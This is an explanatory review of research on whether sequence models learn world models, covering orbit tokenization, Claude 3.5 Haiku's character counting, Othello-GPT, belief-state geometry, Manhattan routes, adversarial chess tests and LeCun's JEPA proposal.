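| 256 | 22,300 | 0.008 | 0.992 |
| 1,024 | 10,000 | 0.13 | 0.87 |

More bins give finer resolution, but each bin then occurs less often in the data, so the model learns less about that bin's neighbours. Longer embeddings don't solve this problem, because adding dimensions improved the map only up to about eight.

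The formula does not extend to large models. For 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, it predicts that the embeddings should miss about one ten-millionth of the variation, but the orbit model's embeddings missed 14%. Liu and colleagues saw the same problem in their larger runs, where adding data helped less and less with 7,000 bins, while cutting the bins to 128 greatly improved the map. The formula may also exaggerate the advantage of small vocabularies, because Liu and colleagues appear to have fitted and scored the probe on the same 32-dimensional embeddings. With 64 bins, a probe with 32 adjustable weights could account for about half of the variation even if the embeddings were random.

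### Why raw coordinates failed at first

Vafa and colleagues found that bins worked better than giving the model the coordinates themselves and training it with squared error, even though the coordinates preserve which values are close together and bins may not.

Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to accumulating error. During training, the model predicts one step at a time from true positions. When it generates an orbit, it has to predict later steps from its own predictions. The first prediction is slightly off, so the second is based on a history unlike any in training and is worse, and the error keeps growing. In their experiments, the simulated planet often fell into the Sun or flew off to infinity.

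Coding a quantity as tokens loses some precision, but it also provides some protection against small errors growing from step to step. If the model's estimate is off by much less than the width of a bin, the most likely token is usually still the right one, and the next step starts from exactly the same input as if there had been no error. The set of possible outputs is also finite, so a planet's predicted position can't leave the grid.

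Continuous models can learn a similar protection if they practise on imperfect histories. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training but kept the true next position as the target:

$$L = \sum_i \left\| r_{i+1} - f(r_i + \sigma\epsilon_i,\ \dots,\ r_0 + \sigma\epsilon_0) \right\|^2$$

Here $r_i$ is the planet's position at step $i$, $f$ is the model, each $\epsilon_i$ is random noise and $\sigma$ sets its size. The model learns to return to the right orbit from a slightly wrong position. Without noise, errors accumulated as before, but with too much noise the model couldn't recognize the orbit. The best value was $\sigma = 0.1$, for orbits with semi-major axes (half the longest diameter of the ellipse) between 0.5 and 2.

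They then compared the two approaches on simulated orbits of a single planet. Each model received 50 positions and generated the next 50. With the best noise level for the continuous models and the best number of bins for the binned models, the continuous models had smaller errors at every amount of training data. Without noise, the continuous models could do worse than the best binned models when there was a lot of data. Vafa and colleagues used a lot of data, which probably explains why they preferred bins.

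### Newton needs a short memory

The continuous models had good coordinates and stable predictions, but they still didn't encode gravitational force precisely. Doing so also required changing how much of the past the model received as input.

Newton's laws need very little of the past. When the time step $\Delta t$ is short, a planet's next position is approximately

$$r_{i+1} \approx 2r_i - r_{i-1} + (\Delta t)^2\, a_i$$

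If the planet kept its speed and direction, the next position would be $2r_i - r_{i-1}$. The last term is the effect of gravity, where the acceleration $a_i$ is the force divided by the planet's mass. A model given only two positions has to compute something equivalent to the force, but a model given a hundred can fit an ellipse to them, as Kepler would have done, and continue along it.

Liu and colleagues trained models with different context lengths and used linear probes to look for the force and the ellipse's parameters. The table gives the approximate R² for the best layer.

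| Positions the model can see | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The longer context also gave more accurate predictions, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them. Training on prediction therefore favours Kepler's method when the model has enough context to use it. Liu, in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, argues that Kepler's method should also count as a world model. People can predict where a ball will land without solving Newton's equations, and when a model has only one task, several world models may work equally well. He suggests training on more varied tasks, since fitting ellipses doesn't help with chaotic motion, and encouraging some attention heads to attend only to the recent past.

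I find the evidence for a "Newtonian" model thinner than the name suggests.

The probes show that a linear readout can recover the force, whereas Vafa and colleagues set a harder test, in which the model had to learn to output forces from a few examples. The physics was also simpler because every orbit had the same central mass, so the force varied only with position and the model didn't have to account for the masses in Newton's law.

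Tokenization was therefore one of several causes of the original failure. Replacing bins with coordinates gave the model an exact map and, after training with noise, better predictions. The model still did not learn Newton's law, because a model with a long memory can predict orbits better without it.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

The orbit model's embeddings gave only a rough map after 20 billion tokens. A language model trained on ordinary text can do better, even for a quantity that isn't written in any token. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, explains how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text.

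If the Gettysburg Address is wrapped at 40 characters per line, its first line is "Four score and seven years ago our", which takes up 34. The next word, "fathers", needs eight more with its space, so it goes on the next line. To predict the line break, a model has to use the length of the current line, the length of the next word and the limit, which it has to infer from earlier lines. Haiku could do this for every width tested, from 15 to 150 characters, usually by the third line.

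When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each count of characters so far, from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, or one-dimensional manifold. Six dimensions of the residual stream captured 95% of its variation. A linear probe on an early layer still predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, even though the counts don't lie along a straight line. Neighbouring counts are close together on the curve, so the model has learned a nearness between counts that its input lacks.

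A curve represents these counts better than a straight line. On a line, neighbouring counts such as 42 and 43 would have to be far enough apart to distinguish, which would make the vector for 150 much longer than the vector for 1. Giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps all the vectors at a similar length and still separates neighbouring counts.

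The model builds the character count from token lengths, which its embeddings encode. In the first layer, several attention heads use the last line break as a reference point. One of them attends to the line break for the first four or so tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the last four to eight tokens. The share of attention on the line break therefore shows roughly how many tokens the line contains. The head converts this to characters, at about four per token, and adjusts for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Each head's output traces a nearly straight line, and the outputs sum to a curve. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

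Other heads compare the count with the line width, which the model stores at the line breaks. A circle is enough to show the principle. Represent a count $i$ by the point at an angle $\theta i$ and a width $k$ by the point at $\theta k$. If a head rotates the count by a further angle $\theta\varepsilon$ and takes the dot product of the two vectors, it gets

$$\cos\big(\theta\,(k - i - \varepsilon)\big)$$

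which is largest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the width. Plain numbers on a line don't allow this. Multiplying count by width gives 2,250 for 45 characters on a line of 50, and 3,000 for 20 characters on a line of 150, although the second line is nearly empty.

Haiku's heads rotate the real curve in much the same way. The model combines about three heads with different offsets, because a single head's output is similar whether 5 or 17 characters remain. Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the likely next word vary along almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. Given one place that needs a line break and one that doesn't, such a boundary ranks the one that needs it higher 91% of the time.

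Interventions support this account. Deleting the six-dimensional part of the activations that holds the count made predictions much worse only where a line break came next. In one example, with 42 of 50 characters used, the model correctly predicted a break before "aluminum". Replacing the activations for 42 with the averages for other counts changed that prediction. Gurnee and colleagues also inserted "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes. Heads that normally attend to the previous line break then attended to the "@@" as well, and the model became less likely to break the line. Most other pairs of characters had only a moderate effect.

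So training on tokens can produce a good representation of a continuous scale. This is probably easier because fixed-width text is common on the internet and there are only 150 values to learn. The task also tolerates some error. After the second layer, probes for the count were still off by about five characters, which may be good enough for most line breaks but not for finding an exact character position, which models do badly in long texts.

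The study also shows that linear probes can easily mislead. Gurnee and colleagues began with them and made little progress. The probes' high R² for the count didn't reveal the curve that the model's heads use. The orbit embeddings might also contain a curve despite their low R², though nobody has shown that they do.

### Maps of places and dates

In an earlier and better-known study, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of about 40,000 places through Llama-2 models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations at the end of its name. R² was 0.88 for the smallest model and 0.91 for the largest. For probes predicting the year in which historical figures died, it was 0.79 and 0.84 for the same two models. Non-linear probes did little better, so most of the information could be read linearly. Predictions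 were less accurate at smaller scales, and R² for places within New York City was only 0.36 even with the largest model.

Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that the activations might encode only which country a place is in, while the probe learns from its labels where each country is. To test this, they left out one country at a time when training the probes. Accuracy fell but stayed well above chance. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this weak evidence for a real map.

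*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) shows how much this flaw matters. Barenholtz repeated the analysis with static word vectors, where each word has one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it in text, and no network processes the name. He also used vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places that share a name.

| Source of the vectors | R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error |
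|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km |

Predicting the average coordinates of each place's true country gives an R² of about 0.96, which is higher than Llama-2's. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions correlated with the true latitude at only 0.36 and with longitude at 0.24. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every set of vectors did worse than guessing the average position of the missing places.

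Llama-2's typical error is still less than a third of that of the article vectors. Barenholtz claims only that a successful probe can't establish that a language model has a map, not that it has none. The probes show that Llama-2 learned from text roughly where places are, without any coordinates as input. It remains doubtful how far its activations are organized like a map within a country.

### Inputs without a vocabulary

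Images can enter a transformer without passing through a vocabulary. A common method cuts the picture into small squares called patches. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels with three colour values per pixel is a list of 768 numbers, which a learned matrix converts into a vector of the size the model needs. A slightly brighter patch gets a slightly different vector. The model can process these vectors alongside the embeddings of text tokens. People often call them image tokens, although they have no integer IDs and don't come from a fixed list. Some other image models use a fixed set of codes.

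The same approach works for measurements. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes PatchTST, which groups several consecutive measurements into one patch. A patch can show the local shape of a series, such as whether it is rising or falling, much better than a single measurement can. Patching also shortens the sequence. *Beyond Tokenization* (2026) uses a simpler linear encoder to feed raw measurements into a language model that answers questions about them. The encoder gives close values close vectors, as with the raw planetary coordinates.

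These designs remove the vocabulary only from the input, so a model that answers in words still outputs tokens. To continue a series with raw values, it needs a different training loss, such as squared error, and some protection against the accumulating errors that sent the simulated planets off course.

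## What next-token prediction requires a model to know

The orbit model predicted the motion of planets almost perfectly without learning Newton's law. How much a good predictor must represent is partly a mathematical question. Researchers have tested the answer on games and other small systems, where they know the true state at every step.

### A walker on a line

Suppose a walker starts at the first of five positions on a line. At each step it moves left, moves right or stays, choosing at random among the moves that keep it on the line. A model reads a record of the walk that uses only the tokens "left", "right" and "stay", none of which gives the walker's position.

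Vafa and colleagues, who tested models on this line as well as on orbits, define a world model as a set of states $\Phi$ and a map $\phi$ that assigns one of those states to every input history $x$. For the walker, $\Phi$ is the set {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. Because every recorded move is legal, the map is

$$\phi(x) = 1 + (\text{number of rights in } x) - (\text{number of lefts in } x)$$

The histories "right, right, left" and "stay, right" both lead to position 2. From there, the same futures are possible with the same probabilities, so a predictor can treat the two histories alike without losing accuracy. In a board game, the states are the possible boards, and $\phi$ maps a list of moves to the resulting board.

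This defines the system's world model, but we also need a test of whether a network has learned it. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) propose a strict test for systems with finitely many states. After every valid history, the network must be able to generate exactly the sequences the system allows. They prove that a network passes if and only if, after every such history, it gives positive probability to the valid next tokens and to no others.

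Perfect next-token prediction is therefore enough to show that a network has a world model, but a network can predict almost perfectly without one. One example is a version of Connect 4 with seven columns of 1,000 spaces each, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes legal moves in more than 99% of states.

Tracking the walker also lowers the penalty only slightly. A model that always tracks the position correctly has an average penalty of 1.405 bits per token in the long run. A model that predicts each token at its overall frequency, regardless of the history, averages 1.577 bits. The difference is only 0.17 bits per token, and it is smaller on a longer line, where the walker is rarely at an end.

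### Beliefs about hidden states

Now suppose that the record begins partway through a walk, and that all five starting positions are equally likely. The model can't be sure where the walker is, but it can assign a probability to each position. This list of probabilities is called a belief state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the rule for updating it after a token $x$:

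$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the old belief, written as a row of probabilities. The matrix $T^{(x)}$ holds, for each pair of states, the probability that a system in the first state produces $x$ and moves to the second. The bottom line, in which $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, is the total probability of $x$, and dividing by it makes the new belief sum to one. For the walker, the rule gives these beliefs:

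| Position | Before any token | After "right" | After four "right"s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 1 |

After one "right", position 2 is the most likely, because a walker at position 1 steps right half the time and a walker in the middle does so only a third of the time. Four "right" steps in a row are possible only if the walker starts at position 1 and ends at position 5.

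To predict as well as possible at every step, a model has to preserve every difference between histories that could affect any later token. For example, all three tokens are equally likely at positions 2, 3 and 4, so a model could merge these positions and still give the right probabilities for the next token. But the walker can go right twice from position 3 and only once from position 4, so a model that has merged them will make a worse prediction one step later.

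For a recurrent network, this follows from a theorem in computational mechanics, a theory of the limits of prediction. A recurrent network carries one vector of fixed size from step to step and can't access earlier tokens, so the vector must contain everything relevant to the future. A transformer can access earlier tokens, so it could ignore the difference between positions 3 and 4 now and count the lefts and rights again at the next token. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication is much less obvious for transformers. They hypothesize that the belief state must be present somewhere across the layers of the residual stream at each position.

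### A fractal in the residual stream

They tested the hypothesis on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and produces the tokens A, B and C. A belief about which state the process is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The beliefs an optimal predictor passes through form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

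Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3 sequences, then fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in its final residual stream to the three probabilities that make up the correct belief. The mapped activations closely reproduced the fractal, and this match emerged gradually during training. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the fitted map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle, so the method doesn't produce fractals from arbitrary data.

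A second process tests whether the transformer tracks more than the next token. Mess3 can't test this because beliefs that are far apart also give very different next-token probabilities. The second process produces two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. An optimal predictor of this process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. The distances between beliefs in the transformer's activations matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, but matched the distances between next-token probabilities with an R² of only 0.31. The activations therefore preserve distinctions that aren't needed to predict the next token.

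The map could recover all of these beliefs only from the activations of all layers together. This is consistent with the hypothesis, since the last layers can discard whatever the next token doesn't depend on. Using all layers also makes the test easier, because it gives the map several times as many inputs.

These processes have three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the transformer computes its beliefs with anything like the update rule. They cite a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts the second process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. So training tends to produce the linear arrangement, but prediction doesn't require it. For natural language, a complete belief state would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a real model could hold only a compressed version.

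### Othello-GPT

In a game without hidden information, the past moves determine the board, so the belief state is a single board. The best-known test uses Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 grid. Each new disc must enclose at least one line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own, and the enclosed discs change colour. The record of a game lists only the square of each new disc, not its colour or which discs it captures. The vocabulary has 60 tokens because the four central squares are full from the start.

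In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorization can't explain this, because a copy trained only on games that did not open with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

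Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the contents of each square. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. Small non-linear networks had an error rate of 1.7% on the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained transformer.

To find out whether the model uses this board, they changed its activations until the probe reported a board with one square altered. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position. Its original predictions, compared with the same altered board, averaged 2.68. On boards that no legal game can reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. The model had never trained on games that led to such boards, so it can't have been recalling which moves usually followed them.

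The linear probes had failed because they classified discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead labelled each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, which raised the accuracy of linear probes from 75% to 99.6%. Because the players alternate, the direction for "mine" corresponds to black on one move and white on the next, so a linear probe can't use it to identify black discs on every move. Changing a disc's owner by adding a direction to the activations worked as well as the earlier method, with 0.10 errors per position.

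Othello-GPT both represents the board and uses it, which a probe alone could not have shown. The model has to work out the board from the list of moves in some more parallel way than updating it after each move. A game has up to 60 moves, and 60 updates that each depend on the one before don't fit into eight layers.

The model may also use shortcuts. From about the thirtieth move, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Changing the model's representation of the board late in the game still changed its predictions, so the model was still using that representation.

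The result holds across several networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama and Qwen. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy in a test without labelled examples.

### Learning something new from the state

A model might use the board to predict moves but not for anything else. Vafa and colleagues tested for this possibility in 2025 with an inductive bias probe, which fine-tunes a trained model on a few examples of a new task and checks whether the model generalizes based on state.

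They gave each position on the line a random label, 0 or 1. For example, positions 1 and 4 might get a 1 and the others a 0. They fine-tuned the model on 100 histories with these labels, recorded its predictions for new histories, and repeated this for 100 sets of labels. If the model generalizes by position, it should always make the same prediction for "right, right, left" and "stay, right", because they end at the same position, and it should often make different predictions for histories that end at different positions.

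Two scores measure this. Let $\hat{y}(x)$ be the fine-tuned model's prediction for history $x$. The score for respecting states is

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat{y}(x) = \hat{y}(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

and the score for distinguishing them is

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat{y}(x) = \hat{y}(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

Both scores average over histories and sets of labels. A model needs to do well on both, because one that always predicts 1 gives the same prediction for histories in the same state but fails to distinguish different states. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

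They tested five architectures. The RNN and LSTM are recurrent networks. Mamba and Mamba-2 are state-space models, which also carry a fixed-size state from step to step. The bracketed numbers in the table are for the same architectures without training on walks or games.

| Architecture | Line, respecting | Line, distinguishing | Othello, respecting | Othello, distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
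| RNN | 0.57 (0.35) | 0.80 (0.75) | 0.63 (0.23) | 0.80 (0.99) |
| LSTM | 0.78 (0.46) | 0.92 (0.72) | 0.56 (0.44) | 0.61 (0.68) |
| Transformer | 0.48 (0.27) | 0.68 (0.74) | 0.70 (0.71) | 0.62 (0.84) |
| Mamba | 0.57 (0.26) | 0.87 (0.77) | 0.68 (0.30) | 0.73 (0.93) |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 (0.24) | 0.86 (0.79) | 0.65 (0.47) | 0.69 (0.90) |

On the line, all five trained networks always made a legal top prediction, but a model can do this by always predicting "stay", which is legal everywhere. A model that generalizes by position could learn all the labels in the new task from one example per position, yet the transformer had the lowest scores of the five trained networks. In Othello, training on the game did not help the transformer treat identical boards alike, and it made the transformer worse at distinguishing different ones.

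The Othello scores come from 210 ten-move openings, all made of the same moves in different orders, so they don't cover the middle of the game. They also vary with the amount of fine-tuning data. With 10 examples, the transformer scored 0.86 for respecting states and 0.36 for distinguishing them. With 500 examples, it scored 0.58 and 0.85.

Vafa and colleagues also trained the networks on tasks that depend on the board, such as reporting after every move whether black or white has more discs. Networks with better inductive bias scores tended to do worse on these tasks, although Vafa and colleagues conclude the opposite. They summarize each network's two scores as the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB) and give its correlation with accuracy on three tasks as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without signs. The published scores of all ten networks, trained and untrained, give correlations of the same sizes, but negative.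 The untrained RNN has by far the highest ratio, because it distinguishes nearly everything, and it is among the worst at all three tasks.

The same experiment shows that training on Othello did teach the networks something useful about the board. It raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96% at identifying which player has more discs, and it helped every architecture on every task.

A low inductive bias score therefore doesn't show that a model doesn't encode the state. The activations also encode other facts about the history, such as the last token or the number of "stay"s, and a model fine-tuned on 100 examples may use those to fit the labels. The score does show that the model doesn't rely on the state when fine-tuned on little data. This matters to anyone who hopes a model trained on orbits or proteins will reveal the laws behind them.

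### States that allow the same next tokens

If the models don't generalize by state, they may generalize by what training rewarded most directly. Vafa and colleagues propose that the models partly merge states that allow the same next tokens. On the line, those states are positions 2, 3 and 4. In Othello, they are different boards with the same legal moves.

To test this, they split the score for distinguishing states into one for pairs of states with the same legal next tokens and one for pairs with different ones. Every architecture scored lower on the pairs with the same next tokens. On the line, the transformer scored 0.63 on these pairs and 0.71 on the others. In Othello, it scored 0.46 and 0.63. The models merge states with the same next tokens only partially, since complete merging would give a score of 0 on those pairs.

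Positions 2, 3 and 4 on the line are adjacent, so a model that merely confuses nearby positions would show the same gap. Othello is better evidence, though boards with the same legal moves may also be similar in other ways.

In a further experiment, they fine-tuned a Mamba model to output the whole board. Even when it got some squares wrong, the predicted board often had exactly the same legal moves as the true one. Some of these matches are expected, because many discs don't affect which moves are legal. But the pattern fits a model that has learned enough of the board to choose a legal move, and less about the rest.

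### A map of Manhattan

The walker's positions form a simple map, while the 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues used a graph of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They turned each taxi journey into a list of its origin, its destination and the compass direction of every step, and trained transformers to predict the next direction. They trained one model on shortest routes, one on shortest routes after random changes to street lengths, and one on random walks through the city.

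The state here is the current intersection and the destination. Two new scores test whether a model tracks this state. The compression score measures whether the model allows the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same state. The distinction score measures whether the model finds the continuations that are valid from one state but not from another. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives every step in it a probability above 1%.

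| Training routes | Legal next step | Intersection read by a linear probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The first model found the shortest route 97% of the time for pairs of places that were not in its training data, yet it almost never treated two routes to the same place as equivalent. This is consistent with the probe's high accuracy, because a probe can find the intersection in the activations after either route even if those activations differ in other ways that can affect the model's predictions.

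Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the routes that the random-walk model generated. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate gave a much better map, so the model's mistakes were not just random.

When the experimenters forced detours by replacing 1% of the first model's steps with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. With 10% replaced, it fell to 8%. The random-walk model still completed 97% of its routes with half of the steps replaced.

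The first two models' low scores partly reflect their data. Shortest routes almost never include a legal turn that leads away from the destination, so a model that gives such a turn a probability below 1% is predicting well. It has learned where drivers go but not the full street map. The random-walk model's data doesn't have this limitation, yet the model still failed to treat routes to the same place as equivalent about half the time.

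The two kinds of Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues trained also differ on these scores. The model trained on random games scored well on both compression and distinction, and it played almost perfectly after detours. The one trained on championship games scored badly on both and failed immediately after detours, although the two models had performed about the same on earlier tests.

### Forcing illegal chess moves

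In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) call a model sound if its chosen move is legal after every legal history. They look for legal histories after which a model chooses an illegal move. One such history proves the model unsound, and the test needs no probability threshold.

Researchers trained 24 transformers on chess, using six sets of games and four training objectives. On ordinary test games, the models trained on the largest sets made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. An adversary then played white against each model, starting from 1,000 ten-move openings. The strongest adversary always chose the legal move that led the model to give the highest probability to an illegal reply.

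No model was sound. This adversary forced an illegal move in 97% of games against the ordinary next-token model trained on 10 million random games. The model trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess failed in fewer than 40% of games, but in 86% when the games began with 60 random legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity explain that a model trained on good play tends to lead games into positions like those in its training data, where it is reliable.

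They also argue that the board found by a probe has little to do with the model's moves. An adversary that chose moves to make the probe's board as wrong as possible was often less effective at forcing illegal moves than one that moved at random. When it did force an illegal move, the move was usually illegal on the probe's board too, so the activations contained enough information to rule it out. In the random-game model just described, this was true of 86% of the illegal moves.

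This is good evidence that a model can fail to use a board that a probe can read, but it does not show that the models never use one. Balogh and Jelasity placed their probes on the last layer, where the model has little left to do except convert the vector into token probabilities. Othello-GPT's board was clearest in the layers before the last, and changing it there changed the model's moves. Balogh and Jelasity also found that the directions that mattered for the probe were nearly perpendicular to those that mattered for the next token. But two unrelated directions in a 768-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular, and a model that had used the board in earlier layers could produce the same result.

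### Tokens, objective or architecture

Coarse tokens can't explain these failures. Each token in the walks, the Othello games and the taxi routes specifies a move exactly, and the history determines the state. The chess models use two or three tokens per move, which also loses no information.

According to earlier work summarized in the Manhattan study, transformers with few layers can represent any system with finitely many states, and they learn to track the state when they are trained with the correct state as a label.

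That makes the objective, together with the data, a likelier cause. Next-token training gives a model little reward for distinguishing some states. Training on expert games or shortest routes also teaches it to treat legal but poor moves almost like illegal ones. Random data helped in both Manhattan and Othello, with the same objective and kind of network.

The chess results suggest that a better training objective may not solve the problem. Some models were trained to predict the probabilities of all legal moves instead of the one move played. The strongest adversary still beat one such model, trained on 10 million random games, 99% of the time. Many of these models suddenly became unreliable when a game went past 150 moves, the maximum in training. Training a model to report the board as well as the next token made almost no difference.

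Architecture also matters, at least in the line experiments. All five networks had the same tokens, data and objective, but the four that carry a fixed-size state from step to step did better than the transformer on both scores. Two histories that end at the same position can leave such a network with similar vectors, and it has no access to the earlier tokens that would distinguish them. A transformer has access to the whole list, so it has less need for a compact state. The orbit experiments also suggest this, since the force became easier to read when the model had access to only two past positions.

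Depth confounds the comparison, because the recurrent networks had two layers and the transformer had twelve. The advantage also disappeared in Othello, where the trained transformer had the highest scores and the LSTM, which had done best on the line, had the lowest. A fixed-size vector can easily hold the state of a line with five positions, but an Othello board is much harder to update after each move, because a single disc can change the colour of others in several directions.

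## The case for predicting representations instead of tokens

Next-token training does little to make a model track parts of the state that don't affect the next token. One response is to change what the model predicts. Its best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, who built the convolutional neural network in the late 1980s and later spent 12 years at Meta. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he left to build world models at a new company, AMI, with about $1 billion in seed funding.

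### LeCun's argument

LeCun proposed his alternative in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The case for it has four premises.

The first is that the physical world is continuous and high-dimensional. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because there are only about 200,000 of them. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and no model can list every image that might come next. If a model outputs a single image instead, it minimises the expected squared error by averaging the possible futures. For a ball that is equally likely to roll left or right, that average shows a half-transparent ball on each side. Many visual details are also unpredictable and unimportant, such as the exact movement of leaves in the background. LeCun therefore wants models to predict a representation that leaves such details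 out.

The second premise is that text carries little information about the world. At a conference in July 2026, LeCun argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) estimates that about 10¹³ tokens of text are available for training, which is 47 terabytes at 4.7 bytes per token. A four-year-old who is awake for 11 hours a day has been awake for about 58 million seconds in total. The child has therefore received more data than the chatbot if the eyes deliver more than roughly 0.8 megabytes per second, about the rate of a compressed high-definition video. But bytes are a crude measure of information, because successive views of a room are almost identical, while people usually write to tell others something they don't know.

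The third premise is that errors compound when a model generates one token at a time. If every token has an independent probability $e$ of ruining the answer, the probability that an answer of $n$ tokens survives is

$$(1-e)^n$$

With $e$ at 0.1%, the formula gives a 37% chance that a 1,000-token answer is correct and a 0.13% chance for a 6,624-token answer. But GPT-5's answers in the picture comparisons averaged 6,624 tokens, and it scored 0.98 out of 1. Either its error rate was far lower than 0.1% or, more plausibly, it could correct some of its mistakes, which the formula assumes is impossible.

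The last premise is that planning requires a system to predict the consequences of its actions. To choose between two ways of moving a cup, a robot needs to predict where the cup will end up in each case. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides by Wollowski (2024), quotes LeCun's view that current models are "very limited" in planning and in their knowledge of how the world works.

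Only the first premise is about discreteness. The second is about text as data, and a model that received the same text as continuous vectors would learn no more about the world. The planning premise is about actions. A model that predicts continuous video without actions can't compare two plans, whereas a chess model can represent every action as a token. Compounding errors affect any model that predicts from its own predictions. The simulated planets flew off course when the model used raw coordinates, and binning the coordinates protected against this.

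### How a JEPA works

LeCun's proposed design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, describes a version small enough to train on a single GPU in a few hours. In one of its tasks, Push-T, an agent drawn as a dot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position.

An encoder with about 5 million parameters converts the current image $o_t$ into a vector $z_t$ of 192 numbers. A predictor with about 10 million parameters takes this vector, the vectors for a few earlier images, and the agent's next action $a_t$, and outputs $\hat{z}_{t+1}$, its prediction of the next image's vector. The loss is the squared distance between this prediction and the encoder's vector for the actual next image, so the model never has to generate the image itself.

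This loss has a trivial solution. If the encoder gives every image the same vector, the predictor is always right and the encodings contain no information. Researchers call this collapse. Some earlier systems avoid it with a frozen encoder from another model, and others add several terms to the loss. LeWorldModel adds one:

$$L = \|\hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2 + \lambda\,\text{SIGReg}(Z)$$

Here $Z$ is a batch of encodings, and $\lambda$, normally 0.1, sets the weight of the second term. SIGReg projects the encodings onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the values along each direction are from a bell curve. Identical encodings have no spread in any direction, so they receive a large penalty.

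To plan, the system needs an image of the goal, which it encodes as $z_g$. It then searches for the actions that minimize the cost

$$C = \|\hat{z}_H - z_g\|^2$$

where $\hat{z}_H$ is the predicted encoding at the end of the plan. The search starts with 300 random action sequences and uses the predictor to estimate where each one leads. It keeps the best 30, draws 300 new sequences from a distribution fitted to them, and repeats this up to 30 times. The agent carries out the resulting plan, takes a new image and plans again.

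A planner of this kind can also obey constraints. Suppose that a function $g$ estimates from an encoding how far the agent has entered a forbidden area, with values above zero meaning that it is inside. The search then becomes

$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_H} C \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(\hat{z}_t) \le 0 \ \text{ for every } t$$

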